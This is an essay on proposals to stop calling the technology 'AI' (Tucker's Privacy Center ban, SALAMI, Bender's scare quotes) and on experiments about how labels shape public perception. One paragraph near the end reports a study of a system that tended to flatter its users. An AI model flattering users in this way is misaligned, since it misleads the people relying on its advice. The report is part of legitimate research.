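# Responses to Emily Tucker's proposal to stop saying "AI", and other proposals to rename it

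## What Tucker proposed in 2022 and who responded to it

"Artificial intelligence" is an umbrella term for chatbots, face matching software, chess programs and much else. John McCarthy introduced it in a 1955 grant proposal, written with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, for a summer research project at Dartmouth College the following year. Not everyone who came to Dartmouth liked the name, and *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* lists cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing and machine intelligence among its rivals. The linguist Emily M. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says it was a marketing term from the start, which let McCarthy pitch a mix of problems to a funder under one name while keeping his distance from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

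In March 2022 Emily Tucker, executive director of the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, announced in *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker 2022) that the Center would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work from that day. The Center, which also calls itself the Privacy Center, does research and advocacy on the harms of digital technology. Its terminology policy applied only to the Center, although Tucker offered her guidelines to anyone who wanted to join in. She wanted writers to describe the technology without a label, so she did not propose a replacement name. Others have proposed one, including the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli, who jokingly suggested "SALAMI" (Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences).

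### The argument

Tucker begins with Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing described an "imitation game" in which an interrogator puts questions to two hidden players, one a person and one a computer, and tries to work out which is which. Most readers take the game as a test for machine intelligence. Tucker thinks they have missed what Turing was doing. On her reading, he never offered the game as a way of finding out whether machines can think. He considered that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and put another in its place: can a person mistake a computer for a human being? (Turing did call the new problem "closely related" to the old one, as Bender notes.)

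Turing also made two predictions, one about computers and one about people, and Tucker's argument depends on distinguishing them. He thought that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

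Tucker wrote some months before the release of ChatGPT and saw no sign that the prediction about computers was close to coming true. She worried that the prediction about people had come true anyway. Journalists and scholars now write casually of machines that judge, interpret, decide, recognise and learn. This language is anthropomorphic, meaning that it credits a machine with human acts or states.

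Tucker argues that people started talking this way because tech companies used their marketing and market control to press the language on everyone else, not because computers had become more like minds. In her account, they were selling enormous processing power applied to enormous datasets rather than a scientific discovery, and they could amass those datasets because governments had failed to govern the companies.

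Tucker takes some of the history from the technology researcher Meredith Whittaker, who compares the industry's capture of computer science with the US military's use of research institutions in the Cold War. Whittaker dates the turning point to 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed how large neural networks could exploit a very large collection of labelled images. Companies then rebranded machine learning and other data-hungry methods as AI, bought up laboratories and start-ups, and pitched the result as a tool for nearly any purpose. Tucker adds that governments were willing customers, because they wanted surveillance powers and could buy them through procurement without much democratic debate.

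Whittaker's history supports the essay's claim that companies rebranded their products, but it does not show that the rebranding, rather than what the products could do, changed how the public talks. AlexNet is an awkward example here because companies had something to rebrand only once the method had begun to work. People also saw minds in machines before the modern industry existed. Bender retells the story of ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversations with it. Tucker says that marketing explains the change only "in large part", which allows for cases like ELIZA, but how large a part is unknown.

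Bender and Tucker also differ a little about when the trouble began. Tucker accepts that the phrase once carried real scientific aspirations, and she objects to how it functions now. Bender thinks it was a problem from the start, in 1955. The Center's policy doesn't depend on which of them is right, because a term with a respectable past can still do harm.

Tucker writes that the phrase is harmful because it now serves "primarily to obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". It replaces careful descriptions that would have let ordinary readers see how a product works. It also discourages people from trying to understand. She cites research by the FrameWorks Institute, which she reads as showing that the public does not know what AI is and assumes that it is cleverer than they are. Companies and governments that want to consolidate power benefit when the public thinks this way.

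Tucker thinks a privacy organisation should take this up because privacy is partly meant to protect people's ability to ask what thinking is, alone and together. She argues that asking whether machines can think also involves asking what it means for human beings to think. She sees a real threat that people will lose agency because they treat computers as authorities and give up on knowing what their own minds can do, not because computers rival human intelligence.

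### The four rules

In place of the three banned terms Tucker gives four guidelines, each with a sample sentence or phrase to replace.

1. **Be specific about what the technology is and how it works.** The Center would no longer write that face recognition "uses artificial intelligence". It might write that tech companies train algorithms on massive data sets to match pictures of faces. Where a full explanation would derail the argument, or lies beyond the Center's expertise, the writer points to an outside source.
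2. **State what is not known, and why, when corporate or government secrecy is the reason.** A claim that employers use AI to analyse workers' emotions becomes a claim that employers use software *advertised* as able to label emotions from photographs and video. The writer then adds that the sellers treat the method as a trade secret.
3. **Name the companies that make and spread the product.**
4. **Attribute agency to the people who build and use the technology, never to the technology.**

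The word "advertised" in the emotion example may be the most valuable edit in the essay. The original sentence implies, without readers noticing, that the software can read emotions, and the revision presents this only as a claim. Writing about policy often takes such claims for granted. Bender cites work by Deborah Raji and colleagues, who found that most writing on AI, including proposed regulation, assumes that the systems work as their makers claim.

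Tucker illustrates naming companies by replacing the sentence "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits". A reader learns from it that states check identities using some advanced technology, but it is hard to know whom to ask about that technology. In Tucker's version, states contract with a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, a face matching algorithm, to do the checking. Her sentence is twice as long, at 26 words to 13, but it identifies the contract, the contractor, the much larger company behind the contractor, and the actual operation, which is comparing faces. A journalist or a claimant can then request the contract, or ask Amazon how often its software matches the wrong person.

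The longer sentence has drawbacks too, because its extra details can be wrong and it goes out of date as soon as ID.me changes supplier. It also reintroduces "recognizing", which is on Tucker's list of human activities that writers wrongly credit to machines, because Amazon has built the word into the product's name.

Most of the improvement in the example comes from the other words, not from deleting "AI". A writer could say that states contract with ID.me, which uses Amazon's AI face matching product, and lose almost nothing. The ban helps because it pushes writers to find out what to put in place of the label. Tucker seems to see it this way too. She calls the terms "crutches" and hopes that the policy will "support intellectual discipline".

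Dropping "machine learning" is more radical than dropping "AI", because many critics of "AI" treat "machine learning" as the honest alternative. The Observer's *Machine-learning systems are problematic. That’s why tech bosses call them ‘AI’*, a column by John Naughton, presents machine learning as the opaque and error-prone reality and AI as the romantic name that distracts from it. Bender, another critic of AI talk, also uses "machine learning" for statistical methods that extract patterns from data. For Tucker, the phrase has the same defect as the others, because it makes learning sound like something a computer does on its own. She suggests "machine training", which sounds like something a person does with a machine. The new term still implies a pupil, though, since people also talk of training students and animals.

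Tucker calls the policy a "creative practice", not a creed or an attempt to set up new taboos. She takes the idea from James Baldwin's essay *Why I Stopped Hating Shakespeare*. Baldwin had felt that English reflected none of his experience, until he suspected that he had only imitated the language and never really used it. Tucker turns this into a "Baldwin Test" to contrast with Turing's. Her own essay still uses "AI", usually in quotation marks but without them in the phrase "AI demon of speculative fiction". She says the Center did not know how the rule would affect its thinking and writing, and that finding out was part of the point.

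### The response

Very few people seem to have responded to Tucker by name, and those who did were mostly friendly. Her essay first appeared on the Center's page on Medium, a blogging site. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, republished it on 17 March 2022. The Digital Government Hub, an online library for public officials, lists it under "Automation + AI" with a short neutral summary. Republishing or listing the essay shows interest in it but is not an endorsement.

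The only easily found assessment of the policy came from Gilbane (2022), a newsletter for people who manage digital content and data, which featured the essay on 16 March. It said Tucker was "certainly correct that words matter", agreed that misuse of the terms was a real problem, and called her guidelines "reasonable". But it doubted her account of motives, arguing that not all misuse comes from the top or from "greed and control" and that plain laziness with language is "a bigger problem".

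That is a fair objection. If most people say "AI" because it is short and everyone else says it, Tucker's political story looks exaggerated, but her rules look better, since requiring writers to be specific is a good remedy for lazy writing. The rules would do much less against a company that blurs its language on purpose, because it wouldn't adopt them. Neither Tucker nor Gilbane measures how much of the misuse is deliberate.

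No sustained rebuttal of Tucker or the Center seems to exist. This is not evidence of agreement, because the policy applied only to one small organisation and people who disliked it could ignore it. Scholars who share her concerns have not always cited the essay either. Bender's encyclopedia article covers much of the same ground, including the marketing and the umbrella term, but its long reference list includes a different essay from Tech Policy Press and not Tucker's.

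Other writers have made similar arguments that should not be counted as responses to Tucker. In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2023) asks how AI came to be treated as a single thing, even as people argue about "it". In a passage that the education writer Stephen Downes quotes, she blames a "strategic vagueness" that serves the term's promoters, which is close to Tucker's complaint about obfuscation. Suchman still gives a working definition of "AI", as a label for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets. Downes thinks this definition is great.

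Advocacy groups have since given advice much like the Center's. *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Consumer Federation of America, urges lawmakers to say exactly which technology a bill covers. *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), also from EPIC, recommends saying that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" rather than that it "changed its mind". Neither text names Tucker, and the second keeps the term "generative AI". Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-sounding language in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and institutions, but it uses "AI" in its own title. The concern behind Tucker's fourth rule evidently has support well beyond the Center, though her ban on the words has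 much less.

It is hard to say how strictly the Center has kept to the ban. In her essay, Tucker set no end date for the experiment and did not promise to report the results. The wider university did not adopt the ban. Georgetown University's *Generative AI at Georgetown*, a later university-wide message, told staff and students that they would soon have access to Gemini, which it described as Google's "AI Assistant".

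## Other proposals: SALAMI, Bender's alternatives and plain description

Writers who object to the term "AI" have three options. They can rename the technology, keep the term but mark it as suspect with scare quotes or mockery, or drop the general label and describe each system, as Tucker does. The proposals below should not be counted as responses to her, because Quintarelli suggested SALAMI more than two years before her essay and most of the later writers seem to have developed their proposals independently.

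Replacing "AI" with "SALAMI" turns "the agency uses AI to detect fraud" into "the agency uses SALAMI to detect fraud". Readers learn nothing more about the agency from the change. Those who know the joke learn that the writer is unimpressed by AI, and everyone else has to look the word up.

With scare quotes it becomes "the agency uses 'AI' to detect fraud". Readers can now tell that the writer doubts something, but they have to guess what. Perhaps the software isn't intelligent, or doesn't work, or is really a room full of clerks. (That last possibility is not far-fetched. Bender cites a report that workers in India were handling Amazon's "just walk out" payment system.)

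A description needs facts that the original sentence lacks, so the ones here are invented: "The agency pays a contractor for software that scores each new claim by how closely it resembles past claims that investigators judged fraudulent. Staff then examine the claims with the highest scores. The agency has not said how many of those claims turn out to be honest." A reader can now ask who the contractor is, and whether the investigators used to single out particular groups. The description also drops "detect fraud", which may matter more than dropping "AI", because both of the shorter versions still imply that the software finds fraud. But it takes 47 words instead of seven, and it doesn't tell the reader that this software belongs with other systems they have heard called AI.

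### New names

Quintarelli published his proposal in November 2019 under a title that began "Let's forget the term AI". He wanted to avoid what he called the "implicit bias" of the existing name, according to a survey of renaming proposals on the website IAI. SALAMI's full name sounds respectable, but the joke needs only the acronym. Quintarelli asked whether SALAMI would develop some form of consciousness, whether it would have emotions, and whether a person could fall in love with one. People have asked all of these questions about AI, as Mark Hurst points out in Creative Good's *Let's call AI something else* (2025). They sound ridiculous when the same technology is named after a sausage, so some of their apparent profundity must come from the word "intelligence".

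The name SALAMI makes every question sound silly, including the good ones, so the joke proves less than it seems to. "Can a SALAMI predict the shape of a protein?" sounds as absurd as the question about love, but the answer is yes, and Bender's own list of things called AI includes software that does it. Using the name can help people notice when a word is making a claim sound plausible, but it doesn't help them judge whether the claim is true.

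Quintarelli also sent his proposal to the mailing list of the Nexa Center, an internet research centre in Turin. A subscriber who signed himself Giacomo (2019) replied in Italian the next day. He liked the idea but thought that "learning", in the full name, was still too anthropomorphic, the same objection that Tucker later made to "machine learning". He also objected to "algorithms", because the systems are actual software, bugs included. With a winking smiley, he suggested keeping the acronym but having it stand for Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences, although "aiming" is hardly less anthropomorphic than "learning".

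Both versions would break Tucker's rules. "Learning Algorithms" breaks her fourth rule because it credits the software with the learning. An expansion that avoided this would still break the other three, because SALAMI covers the same range of technologies as "AI". A writer can use "SALAMI" without finding out what the product does, who sells it, or what the seller is keeping secret.

The name spread as a joke. In March 2023 the science fiction author and activist Cory Doctorow recommended it in *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* (Doctorow, 2023), as a "tonic" against imagining a mind behind machine-made text. He credited it to "an Italian MP" and added questions of his own, such as whether a SALAMI deserves human rights. The novelist James Enge picked it up from Doctorow in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?* A browser extension replaces "AI" and "artificial intelligence" with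 "SALAMI" on web pages. ExtLens, a catalogue of such extensions, lists it under "fun" and gives its last update as April 2023. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna include SALAMI among their favourite substitutes. "Systematic" appears as "Systemic" in the passage as Creative Good quotes it.

The extension shows the weakness of a replacement name. A find-and-replace program can put "SALAMI" into every article on the web without anyone learning anything about the systems described. It could not have produced Tucker's sentence about unemployment benefits, which required someone to find out about ID.me.

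More sober names have the same problem. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggests "applied statistics", which IAI presents as a less "sexy" label. It suits much of what companies sell as AI, but not a chess program that follows hand-written rules, and Bender notes that researchers have always tried rule-based methods alongside statistical ones. A new name can also make the technology sound grander. In September 2026, the US government told its agencies to say "Super Intelligence".

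### Scare quotes and ridicule

Bender makes the fullest case for distrusting the term, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The Dartmouth proposal already covered programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and "self-improvement" by machines. The label now covers software that plays Go, translates, transcribes speech, recommends things to buy and matches photographs of faces, as well as systems that supposedly tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal.

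Bender sees this lumping together as part of the sales pitch. If one thing seems to do all of these jobs, it looks like something that can learn as flexibly as a person. Chatbots contribute most to this impression, because people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, and they do the same with a chatbot's text. When the same word covers a chatbot and a fraud-scoring program, the program's sellers can benefit from some of that impression. Tucker's account is mostly about what the word hides, while Bender adds that it carries credibility from one product to another.

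Bender's claim that these are all separate systems, each built for its purpose, is less accurate than it was. It is still true of a face matcher, but companies now sell single models that translate, write software, describe photographs and answer questions, and a general label for those is more than a marketing trick. Her objection to grouping such a model with a face matcher still holds, but objecting to any general label for it would require a different argument.

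Bender usually keeps the term "AI" in her own writing but qualifies it. In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of 'AI'* (2024), she puts it in scare quotes and explains in a note that it is poorly defined and mainly serves marketing. On slides for a talk in February 2026, she said she would use it to mean the products sold as "AI" and the ideology that automating "intelligence" is possible and valuable.

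Her encyclopedia article is even titled "Artificial Intelligence". She declines to define the term and organises the article by what people do with it. In the headings, she describes AI as a research field, an approach to cognitive science, a parlor trick, an ideology, and a way to hide labour, shift accountability and centralise power. The article would have been almost impossible to write under the Center's rule, because the term is its subject and what readers would look up.

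Bender and Hanna take a ruder approach in *The AI Con*, asking readers to imagine scare quotes around every "AI" or replace it with a ridiculous phrase. Their suggestions, as quoted by Creative Good, include SALAMI, "mathy maths", "a racist pile of linear algebra" and, for large language models only, "stochastic parrots". Their reason, in a passage quoted by Voices of VR, is that people use the phrase "artificial intelligence" when they stand to profit from others believing that their technology resembles humans. On their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they call the method "ridicule as praxis". At a live recording in 2026, Bender had the audience shout "mathy maths" whenever anyone said "model".

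An audience that will shout "mathy maths" probably didn't need persuading. People who find ChatGPT useful are more likely to conclude from "a racist pile of linear algebra" that the writer's mind is made up. The phrase also makes a factual accusation. Bender cites evidence of racist results from particular systems, including one that served adverts suggesting a criminal record alongside names associated with African Americans. That evidence supports the accusation against those systems, but the accusation is weaker when aimed at everything called "AI".

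Bender and her co-authors coined a more descriptive term, "stochastic parrots", in 2021 for language models that produce text by combining word forms according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. In *Stochastic Parrots*, a later essay on the phrase, Bender denies ever having said that "AI is a stochastic parrot", which is consistent with her view that "AI" isn't any one thing. Researchers disagree about whether "without reference to meaning" fairly describes what these models do, so using the phrase still means taking a side on a question that a plain description could leave open.

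Some of the other substitutes are partly descriptive. GeekWire reports that Bender and Hanna would call ChatGPT a "conversation simulator" and the image generator DALL-E a "synthetic media extruding machine". These names describe what the systems produce, but not how good it is. At least one blog outside their circle has adopted the verb "extrude". Curmudgucation (2025), which covers education, did so in July 2025, while admitting that using more accurate language was "not easy and not yet automatic" and that borrowing this word had felt like theft.

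### Describing the system

Bender is more persuasive when she stops joking, as in *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), an April newsletter post in which she asks scientists not to call their statistical modelling "AI". She starts with an article from her own university's newsroom about a professor "using AI" to improve hearing aids. She sets it beside WIRED's reports on DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the US government. One DOGE member was adding code from an AI tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs' software. DOGE also planned to rewrite the Social Security Administration's code in months, although an earlier plan had allowed five years.

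Bender imagines an ordinary reader who sees both stories and concludes that if AI can now adjust hearing aids, it can probably run government services. In her view, a scientist who uses the word lends credibility to Musk. She offers no evidence that readers reason this way, though it is easy to believe that some do. She admits that researchers may feel they need the word to win grants, but thinks that sound work will look better if it is described more precisely.

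The hearing-aid story also shows that the label can take the place of an explanation of how a system works. Bender thought the system probably modelled incoming sound, amplification settings and feedback from users, but she had to guess because the article didn't say so directly. The university newsroom had access to the professor and could have asked how it worked.

Dropping "AI" would not be enough for Bender, because the words around it can mislead as well. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, sort the misleading wording by what it implies about the machine. (Nanna Inie works at the IT University of Copenhagen.)

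- **A mind.** This covers verbs such as "think" and "understand", and nouns such as "reasoning" and "skills". Words for mental failures count too: to say that a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention.
- **An agent.** "ChatGPT helps the students" hides the people who built the system and those who chose to use it. "Co-write" and "co-create" turn a tool into a colleague.
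- **A partner in conversation.** Someone who "asked" a chatbot a question, and says that it "told" them something or "lied", is crediting it with an intention to communicate.

Bender and Inie trace the complaint to the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 made fun of researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He told them to use a label such as "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood anything. Bender and Inie advise saying what people use a system to do, and writing that it is "good for" something rather than "good at" it.

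Parts of the list are too strict. One objection is to the sentence "AI systems need more and more power every year", but people say that cars need petrol without mistaking them for animals. The sentence does hide the fact that companies are choosing to build bigger systems. "Good for" can also lose information, since a reader may want to know how often a translation program gets a sentence right, as well as who finds it useful. A writer can add the error rate without crediting the program with a skill.

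In June 2026 Bender and Inie published a longer guide to wording in the newsletter that accompanies the podcast. In a passage quoted on the blog onfocus (2026), they add job titles to the list. They write that calling a system a "tutor" describes what a developer might wish to build and devalues the work of real tutors. They recommend calling these systems tools or products that people use.

Much of this matches Tucker's fourth rule, on attributing agency to people. But Bender and Inie don't name her, and Bender doesn't mention her in the 2024 paper or the appeal to scientists. The only link is that Tech Policy Press lists Tucker's essay as related reading beside Bender and Inie's article. Since 2020, Bender had been criticising claims that language models understand language, so she could have reached the idea without Tucker.

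Some people who build the technology have also objected. Michael I. Jordan, a leading authority on machine learning, complained in 2021 that people were getting confused about what AI meant. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, he said they talked as if computers contained "some kind of intelligent thought" that was competing with humans, and added, "We don't have that". The headline's demand is milder than Tucker's, since a writer could still call some things AI. Jordan's complaint also depends on what computers could do in 2021, so progress can undermine it, whereas Tucker's advice to name the contractor would be just as good if the contractor's software were brilliant.

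Advocacy groups have a more practical reason to be specific. Williams and Winters (2025), writing for EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, say there is no single thing called "AI". They concede that this may seem like a technicality, but argue that a chatbot for children and an algorithm that sets prices do different kinds of harm and so need different rules. EPIC asked for less in its January 2026 appeal, which mostly concerns verbs and does not propose changing the label.

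Individual writers usually compromise by using a narrower technical term. Wayfare's *10 Ways Not to Talk about Artificial Intelligence* calls "AI" a "mystifying acronym" and advises using the full phrase once, then naming the specific technology, such as large language models, machine translation or recommendation systems. This is much easier than following Tucker's rules, and it at least distinguishes a chatbot from a face matcher. But "the agency uses a large language model to detect fraud" still leaves out who supplied the model, what data it processes, and what happens to the people it flags.

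Some terms don't need replacing. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (Horgan, 2026) describes a librarian asking Bender for a more descriptive label than "data centers". Bender couldn't think of one on the spot, so Horgan offered "Heat-Wave-Inducing Plagiarism Factories", which is a worse description than "data centers".

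## Does the word mislead, and is it too useful to drop?

A writer who gives up "AI" presumably hopes to change what readers believe. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. The term leads people to overrate or misunderstand the systems it covers.
2. Different wording would change that.
3. The alternatives communicate at least as well.
4. The gain is worth the cost of leaving common usage.

Tucker argues for the first claim and mostly takes the second for granted. Even if both were false, her rules could still be worth following, since naming ID.me helps a journalist whether or not it changes anyone's opinion of computers. The ban on the words would be harder to justify.

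### What people take "AI" to mean

Tucker's evidence about the public comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) describes 25 two-hour interviews with members of the public about AI in policing, child welfare and health care. The interviewees used "AI" for almost any new and impressive technology. They thought of Fitbits but tended to overlook Google's search engine and the software that selects social media posts. They often treated prediction as a kind of seeing, either into the future or through cameras. One person suggested implanting AI "chips" in at-risk children so that social workers could watch over them at all hours.

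Tucker's reading of the interviews is only half right. The interviewees were unsure what AI is, but they thought it cleverer than people only at some tasks. They ranked it above people at jobs they thought consisted of gathering and searching information, such as detective work, and below people at jobs that called for care or for adapting to an individual. One interviewee thought a robot looking after children or sick patients was as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

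The researchers also had trouble identifying what counts as AI. They say people too readily assume that devices such as Siri and Alexa depend centrally on AI, and they give MRI scans as an example of something that is AI. Most engineers would classify these the opposite way, because voice assistants need speech recognition and an MRI scanner can work without AI. If people who set out to correct the public can't classify the examples correctly, the term is probably a bad one. This may be better evidence for Tucker's position than anything the interviewees said.

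Still, these interviews can't show that the word caused the confusion, because nobody asked a second group about the same systems under another name. The finding Tucker quotes about seeing into the future concerns "predictive algorithms", so a narrower term might not have helped. Conklin and colleagues advised communicators to explain what they mean by "AI", and to say at the start if they mean predictive algorithms, but did not suggest dropping the word.

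### What happens when researchers change the label

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) varied the name in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* In their first online experiment, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, with no description of any system, and rated it on five-point scales. The choice of term explained 18 percent of the variance in ratings of competence and 14 percent in ratings of humanlike traits such as intentions. "Artificial intelligence" scored higher on humanlike traits than most of the other terms. It also scored higher on competence than "machine learning", "algorithm", "automated system", "decision support system" or "sophisticated statistical model".

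The word does have the associations that Tucker dislikes, but "computer" and "computer program" also scored fairly high on competence, and neither term refers to intelligence. The label also stopped mattering when the same participants judged whether the technology would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks. Whichever term they had seen, they favoured the machine for predicting the weather and the human for diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suspect that the direct comparison led people to treat every term as simply "not a human". They may be right, but that weakens Tucker's case, because her worry that people think AI is cleverer than they are is also about how people compare it with humans.

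In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story in which either a human manager or a system with one of six names assigned an employee's maintenance work in a factory or judged his performance in a call centre. Overall, readers trusted the system less when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model". They also thought it less fair than when it was called an "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model". The label had no detectable effect on whether they thought the procedure was just.

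These results are awkward for anyone who wants to replace "AI" with a more sober name, although people can distrust something because they think it's powerful. When the system was judging Chris's performance, people trusted it more as a "sophisticated statistical model" than under any other machine label. When it was assigning his maintenance work, they trusted it least under that label. A writer who adopts Ted Chiang's "applied statistics" to make readers more sceptical might therefore make them more comfortable with software that grades workers. Bender and Inie appear to have this paper in mind when they write that "artificial intelligence" may be especially problematic because people associate it with high competence, but they don't mention that people also trusted it less.

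### What happens when researchers change the description

Other experiments have tested anthropomorphic language more broadly. The one closest to Tucker's proposal is in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which Bender co-wrote and which cites the Center's policy in its introduction. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two tutoring apps, and wrote two short pitches for each product, one humanlike and one plain. Each of the 954 participants saw every pair, with one product described in humanlike terms and the other in plain terms, and said which they would trust more, which would give better output, or both.

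People chose the products described in humanlike wording 51 percent of the time on both questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, so there was no overall sign that such wording won trust. Some products did better with humanlike wording and some with plain wording. In the first round, descriptions with words like "know" and "decide" had a clear advantage, but it disappeared when the researchers moved that kind of wording to different products. In their comments, people mostly talked about the stakes, and one said they would sooner trust software to move goods than passengers.

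At least one author had reason not to want this result, which makes it more believable. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the word "AI", because the plain pitches changed many words at once and some of the product names, such as "AI Scan Guards", included "AI" anyway.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used longer texts and a better comparison. Their 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Four groups read about either large language models or recommendation systems, in either humanlike or plain wording. A fifth group read articles on the dangers of AI, so that the researchers could check whether one sitting was enough to change anyone's mind.

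The articles about danger shifted people's views substantially and led them to describe chatbots in more humanlike terms. Whether the wording was humanlike or plain had little or no effect on their views about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing or AI's overall impact on society. Hou and colleagues add that a 2025 study by Dorsch and Deroy also found no overall effect of wording on judgments of AI products. But even the plain version of Hou and colleagues' text refers to "today's AI boom", so their study didn't test the Center's ban either.

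An experiment on warning labels suggests that the word "AI" matters less than the information that comes with it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) covers 2,610 people who used a system that tended to flatter them. Telling people only that the system was AI had no detectable effect compared with no notice. Warning them about flattery lowered their trust in the system slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but did little to make them less susceptible to its advice. The experiment therefore only weakly supports Tucker's preference for specific description.

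All of these experiments share a weakness that is hard to fix, which is that their participants had already been reading and hearing about AI for years. If that usage has shaped how people think, it has shaped everyone in the study, and there is no unexposed group to compare them with. Changing the words in one text is a weak test of what years of exposure may have done. Hou and colleagues accept that gradual exposure could have effects they could not detect.

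But the same point counts against the Center's policy as a way of changing minds. Its readers meet "AI" everywhere else, so dropping the term from its own publications only slightly reduces their exposure to it. The second premise might be true when a whole society changes its vocabulary but false when only one organisation does.

### Whether the alternatives communicate as well

Plain descriptions can mislead people in ways that "AI" does not. In the study by Inie and colleagues, the humanlike pitch for an assistant called Cameron described it as "powered by artificial intelligence", and the plain pitch described it as "powered by automatic pattern matching". A participant who read the plain pitch wrote that they would trust Cameron with their data "more than any AI". Another chose a legal program because it "doesn't use neural networks", although the researchers had only renamed them "weighted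 networks".

Only a few people made this mistake, but it is a serious one. These readers were already wary of AI, and the more accurate description left out the word that would have put them on guard. Tucker's rules might have prevented some of the damage by having writers name the manufacturer. A writer could also call the product "software of the kind sold as AI", which breaks the ban but tells readers what they need to know.

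In January 2024 the programmer Simon Willison complained that the narrower technical terms have a similar problem. Willison (2024), in *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence*, was responding to general objections to the term "AI" and did not name Tucker. He had spent a year writing about "large language models", but most people still didn't know what they were, so he kept having to begin articles by explaining that LLMs were the technology behind ChatGPT and Google Bard. Some people had also started saying "large multimodal models", because the models had begun to handle images as well as text.

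His objection to "LLM" is a good one, but his workaround is close to what Tucker recommends. "The technology behind ChatGPT" names a product, and readers understand it without the word "AI". But product names can go out of date, as Bard's did when Google renamed it the following month. The workaround also covers only one kind of system, so someone writing about chatbots, face matching and fraud scoring together still needs a word for all of them, or a long list.

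The FrameWorks Institute keeps the word and explains it. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, then describe the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. The accompanying *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) includes among its evidence surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Two messages about the people behind AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 percent, compared with a group that read nothing.

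These effects are small, and a comparison group that read some other text about AI would have been more informative. The definition also isn't very accurate, because it leaves out rule-based programs. Still, the messages achieved some of what Tucker wants from her fourth rule, on attributing agency to people, and they used the word "AI" throughout. Every definition FrameWorks tested also used the word, so its research gives no reason to think that removing it would have achieved more.

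### The cost of leaving common usage

Willison also argued that people need an agreed term, that "AI" is good enough, and that its original meaning still fits. McCarthy's 1955 proposal was to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. That is a decent description of what companies are now building, but a much worse one of face-matching software.

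The 1955 proposal also rests on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. But the makers of large language models trained them on huge amounts of text without first working out a precise description of how people use language. So the proposal's list of ambitions fits today's systems, but it doesn't describe how they work, which is the subject of Tucker's first rule.

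Willison also points out that "artificial intelligence" names a field of research. Stanford had a laboratory under that name from 1963, and a journal followed in 1970. Historians of the field and students looking for a course can't avoid the term. But the name of a field doesn't have to be the name of a product. "Physics", for example, names a discipline but isn't used as a label for selling cars. Researchers who followed Bender's appeal to scientists would lose more than the Center does through its ban, because funders and colleagues search for the term.

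The most common objection is probably that the term is too entrenched to change. Bender and Inie reply that people learn patterns of language from one another, so wording that sounds odd today can become ordinary if enough people keep using it. This is true of language in general, but they give no example of critics driving a term as widespread as "AI" out of use. In a comment that Willison quotes, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz says he thinks marketers and executives use the term because the public misunderstands it, and that its main purpose has become deceptive. But he also thinks much of the deception is unintentional, because a company that insists on "LLMs" struggles when its customers, its rivals and the press all say "AI".

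Avoiding "AI" therefore harms some organisations more than others. A start-up that avoids the term may lose investors. A small research centre loses much less, because its readers will tolerate a longer sentence, though the centre may be harder to find.

Another complaint is that arguing about the word gets in the way of arguing about the technology. Willison asked people to resist interrupting every discussion with "well actually, AI is a bad name for it". He had at first put this more harshly, and readers thought he was saying that critics of the term were wasting their time. Two days later, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence*, Willison (2024) apologised for being "rude and unfair" and accepted that there were many good arguments against the term. He would keep using it because he preferred to give in to "the larger cultural momentum" and focus on explaining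 what the systems do, but he called this a personal decision and said he had been wrong to imply that others should do the same.

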